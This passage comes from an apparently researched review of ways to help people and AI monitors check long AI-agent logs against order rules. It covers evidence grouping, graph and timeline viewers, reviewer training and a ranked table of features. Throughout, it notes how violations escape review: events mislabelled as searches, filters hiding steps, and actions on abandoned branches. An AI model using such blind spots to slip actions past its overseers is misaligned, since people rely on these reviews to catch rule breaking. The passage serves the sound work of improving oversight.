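3. It groups the behaviours by task and keeps them in their original order within each group.
4. The monitor reads this arrangement and cites the identifiers that support its findings.

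The program uses no AI in the first three steps, so they can't introduce invented events or misleading paraphrases. On the real sessions, all eight models cited at least one correct piece of evidence more often with the arrangement than with the original log. The average share of sessions in which they did so rose from about 51% to 56%. For the three models tested by length, success with the original log fell from 67% on the shortest third of sessions to 42% on the longest third, where the arrangement raised it by about 11 percentage points.

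The researchers ran these tests on AI monitors and did not measure whether the arrangement helped people review logs more accurately. They also added the method to a coding agent in five research cases, and the agent disclosed problems, such as test data leaking into training data, that it had not disclosed without the method. Five chosen cases illustrate how the method could help but can't show how often it would.

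Grouping by task could separate the two events that matter under an order rule. For example, step 14 might belong to "find an address" and step 71 to "prepare the spreadsheet". The grouping keeps each behaviour's position in the log, so a reviewer could still work out which came first, but only after finding both.

### Timelines, filters, search and branching views

Most agent logs are long lists. *Atlas* (2026) points out that comparing findings in such a list can require moving between distant entries and remembering their details. Some of the researchers in its study had made their own tables and graphs for questions that were hard to answer from the log.

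Several new tools display runs in other ways, but few studies have measured whether people judge runs more accurately with them. The best result comes from *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool called VibeTrace. VibeTrace draws a coding agent's run as a graph, marks failed actions in red and shows a separate branch wherever the user sent the agent back to try something else. Users can click an action to open its log entry, and can filter actions by running time or amount of text processed.

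Twenty people with experience of coding agents answered ten multiple-choice questions, each about an excerpt from a real run, with five excerpts shown in VibeTrace and five as ordinary logs. Accuracy was 95% with VibeTrace and 76% with the logs, and the average time per question was 44.0 seconds with VibeTrace and 99.7 seconds with the logs.

Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGUI*, had eight people look up facts about agent runs, such as how long a stage took or which files the agent produced. Their interface includes a timeline and a feed that separates different kinds of action. Accuracy was 93% with this interface and 80% with an existing viewer, though one participant's score of 50% with the existing viewer accounted for part of the gap.

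| Study | Participants | What they had to do | Accuracy with the older display | Accuracy with the new display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 12 | Decide whether the agent's answer was right | 73% | 77% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 14 | Check the agent's answer and correct it if necessary | 75% | 82% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 8 | Look up facts about a run | 80% | 93% |
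| Yan and colleagues | 20 | Explain events or locate errors in an excerpt | 76% | 95% |

The new displays helped more when people had to answer a specific question about what happened in a run than when they had to decide whether the agent's answer was right. The studies used different people and tools, so the type of question may not explain the difference. If it does, the displays may also help reviewers check order rules, because "when did the agent first open a client file?" is a question about what happened. But the participants answering factual questions knew what to look for, whereas a log reviewer has to recognise that a file was opened even when the event is labelled as a search.

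Some features that helped with errors would do little for order violations. Red marks on failed actions would miss steps 14 and 71, since both succeeded. A filter for slow or expensive actions could hide both steps. On a branching view, a reviewer might ignore an abandoned branch, although a client file opened there may still count under the rule and an email sent there has still gone out. When branches show sub-agents working in parallel, the display needs a shared time axis so that the reviewer can compare the order of events across them.

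For other tools, the evidence is mostly about preference, or consists of examples:

- **Graph views.** *Graph of Trace* (2026) reports that experts gave its graph an average of 4.43 for interpretability, and gave reading raw logs and code 2.51 for usability. These are opinions about two different qualities, so they don't show that experts made fewer mistakes. In *Graphectory Viewer* (2026), participants answered 84% of questions correctly with a graph, but everyone used it second, after practising similar tasks in a text viewer.
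- **Filtered timelines.** *Agent ATO* (2026) shows one timeline of all actions and separate ones for discovery, reading, writing and execution. It illustrates their use with example cases. In the running example, the search might appear under discovery and the upload under execution, so someone who looked at one filtered timeline at a time would never see the two events together.
- **Labelled timelines.** *Transect* (2026) puts labels for different activities on a single timeline and links them to the original transcript. That would suit an order rule better, provided the labels included opening client files and sending things outside.

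None of these studies measured the effect of search separately. Searching for a client's name would help if the name appeared in the preview at step 14, but a search that found nothing could falsely reassure the reviewer.

### Calibrated examples for reviewers

Training may help reviewers apply a rule the same way. In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five people compare the route planned by a self-driving system with the one an expert driver took. In each of 151 scenes, the five decided whether the planned route added a danger, and they could answer "not sure".

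Three of the five annotators were researchers on the project, but only one of them knew the full labelling scheme. The other two researchers at first labelled less consistently, much as the two outside annotators did. The team then added examples to the instructions, showing how to compare the routes, when to count a possible future danger and when to answer "not sure". The researchers became substantially more consistent and eventually agreed in 79% of cases (κ = 0.71).

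The team did not publish a figure for agreement before the examples, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The result also concerns agreement, not accuracy. The annotators from outside the project agreed less, but they did not receive the same training and aren't a fair comparison.

To train reviewers on an order rule, the company could reuse the short test logs that reveal misread or unclear rules, adding a verdict and an explanation to each. If every example used an explicit "open file" command, reviewers might agree with one another but all miss step 14. The company should therefore test reviewers on new logs with seeded violations, including some that look different from those in the examples.

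More detail does not always help AI reviewers either. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which tested AI overseers rather than people, found that more elaborate accounts of an assistant's checks raised false alarms from 58% to 96% in the most susceptible model, while the models' detection of errors stayed near 100%.

### Which features have the best evidence

No published study appears to have tested any of these features on people applying order rules to long logs. They are ranked below by the strength of the evidence from related tasks, strongest first.

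| Rank | Feature | Best evidence | Tested on order rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A structured view of the run, linked to the original log | Higher accuracy in two small controlled studies of factual questions and error location | No |
| 2 | Highlighted evidence linked to its source | Faster checking in a controlled study, with no significant gain in accuracy and higher confidence | No |
| 3 | A checklist of requirements and assumptions | The best result in an unbalanced comparison, but no more errors caught in the controlled study that combined it with other aids | No |
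| 4 | Calibrated examples in the instructions | More consistent labels among three researchers, with no measure of accuracy | No |
| 5 | Evidence grouped into behaviours | Better results for AI monitors, with no measurement of human reviewers | No |
| 6 | Filtered timelines | Example cases only | No |

None of these studies tried the most natural display for an order rule. Once the agent opens a client file, a line such as "client file open since step 14" would stay on the screen, and the viewer would mark every later transfer. This display would rely on the same event labels as a computed verdict, so if the software missed the client file, no warning would appear. Reviewers might then pass the run more confidently than if they had read the plain log, as participants did when they missed errors with the checklist. Any test of such a display should include runs in which the software fails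 to recognise the client file.
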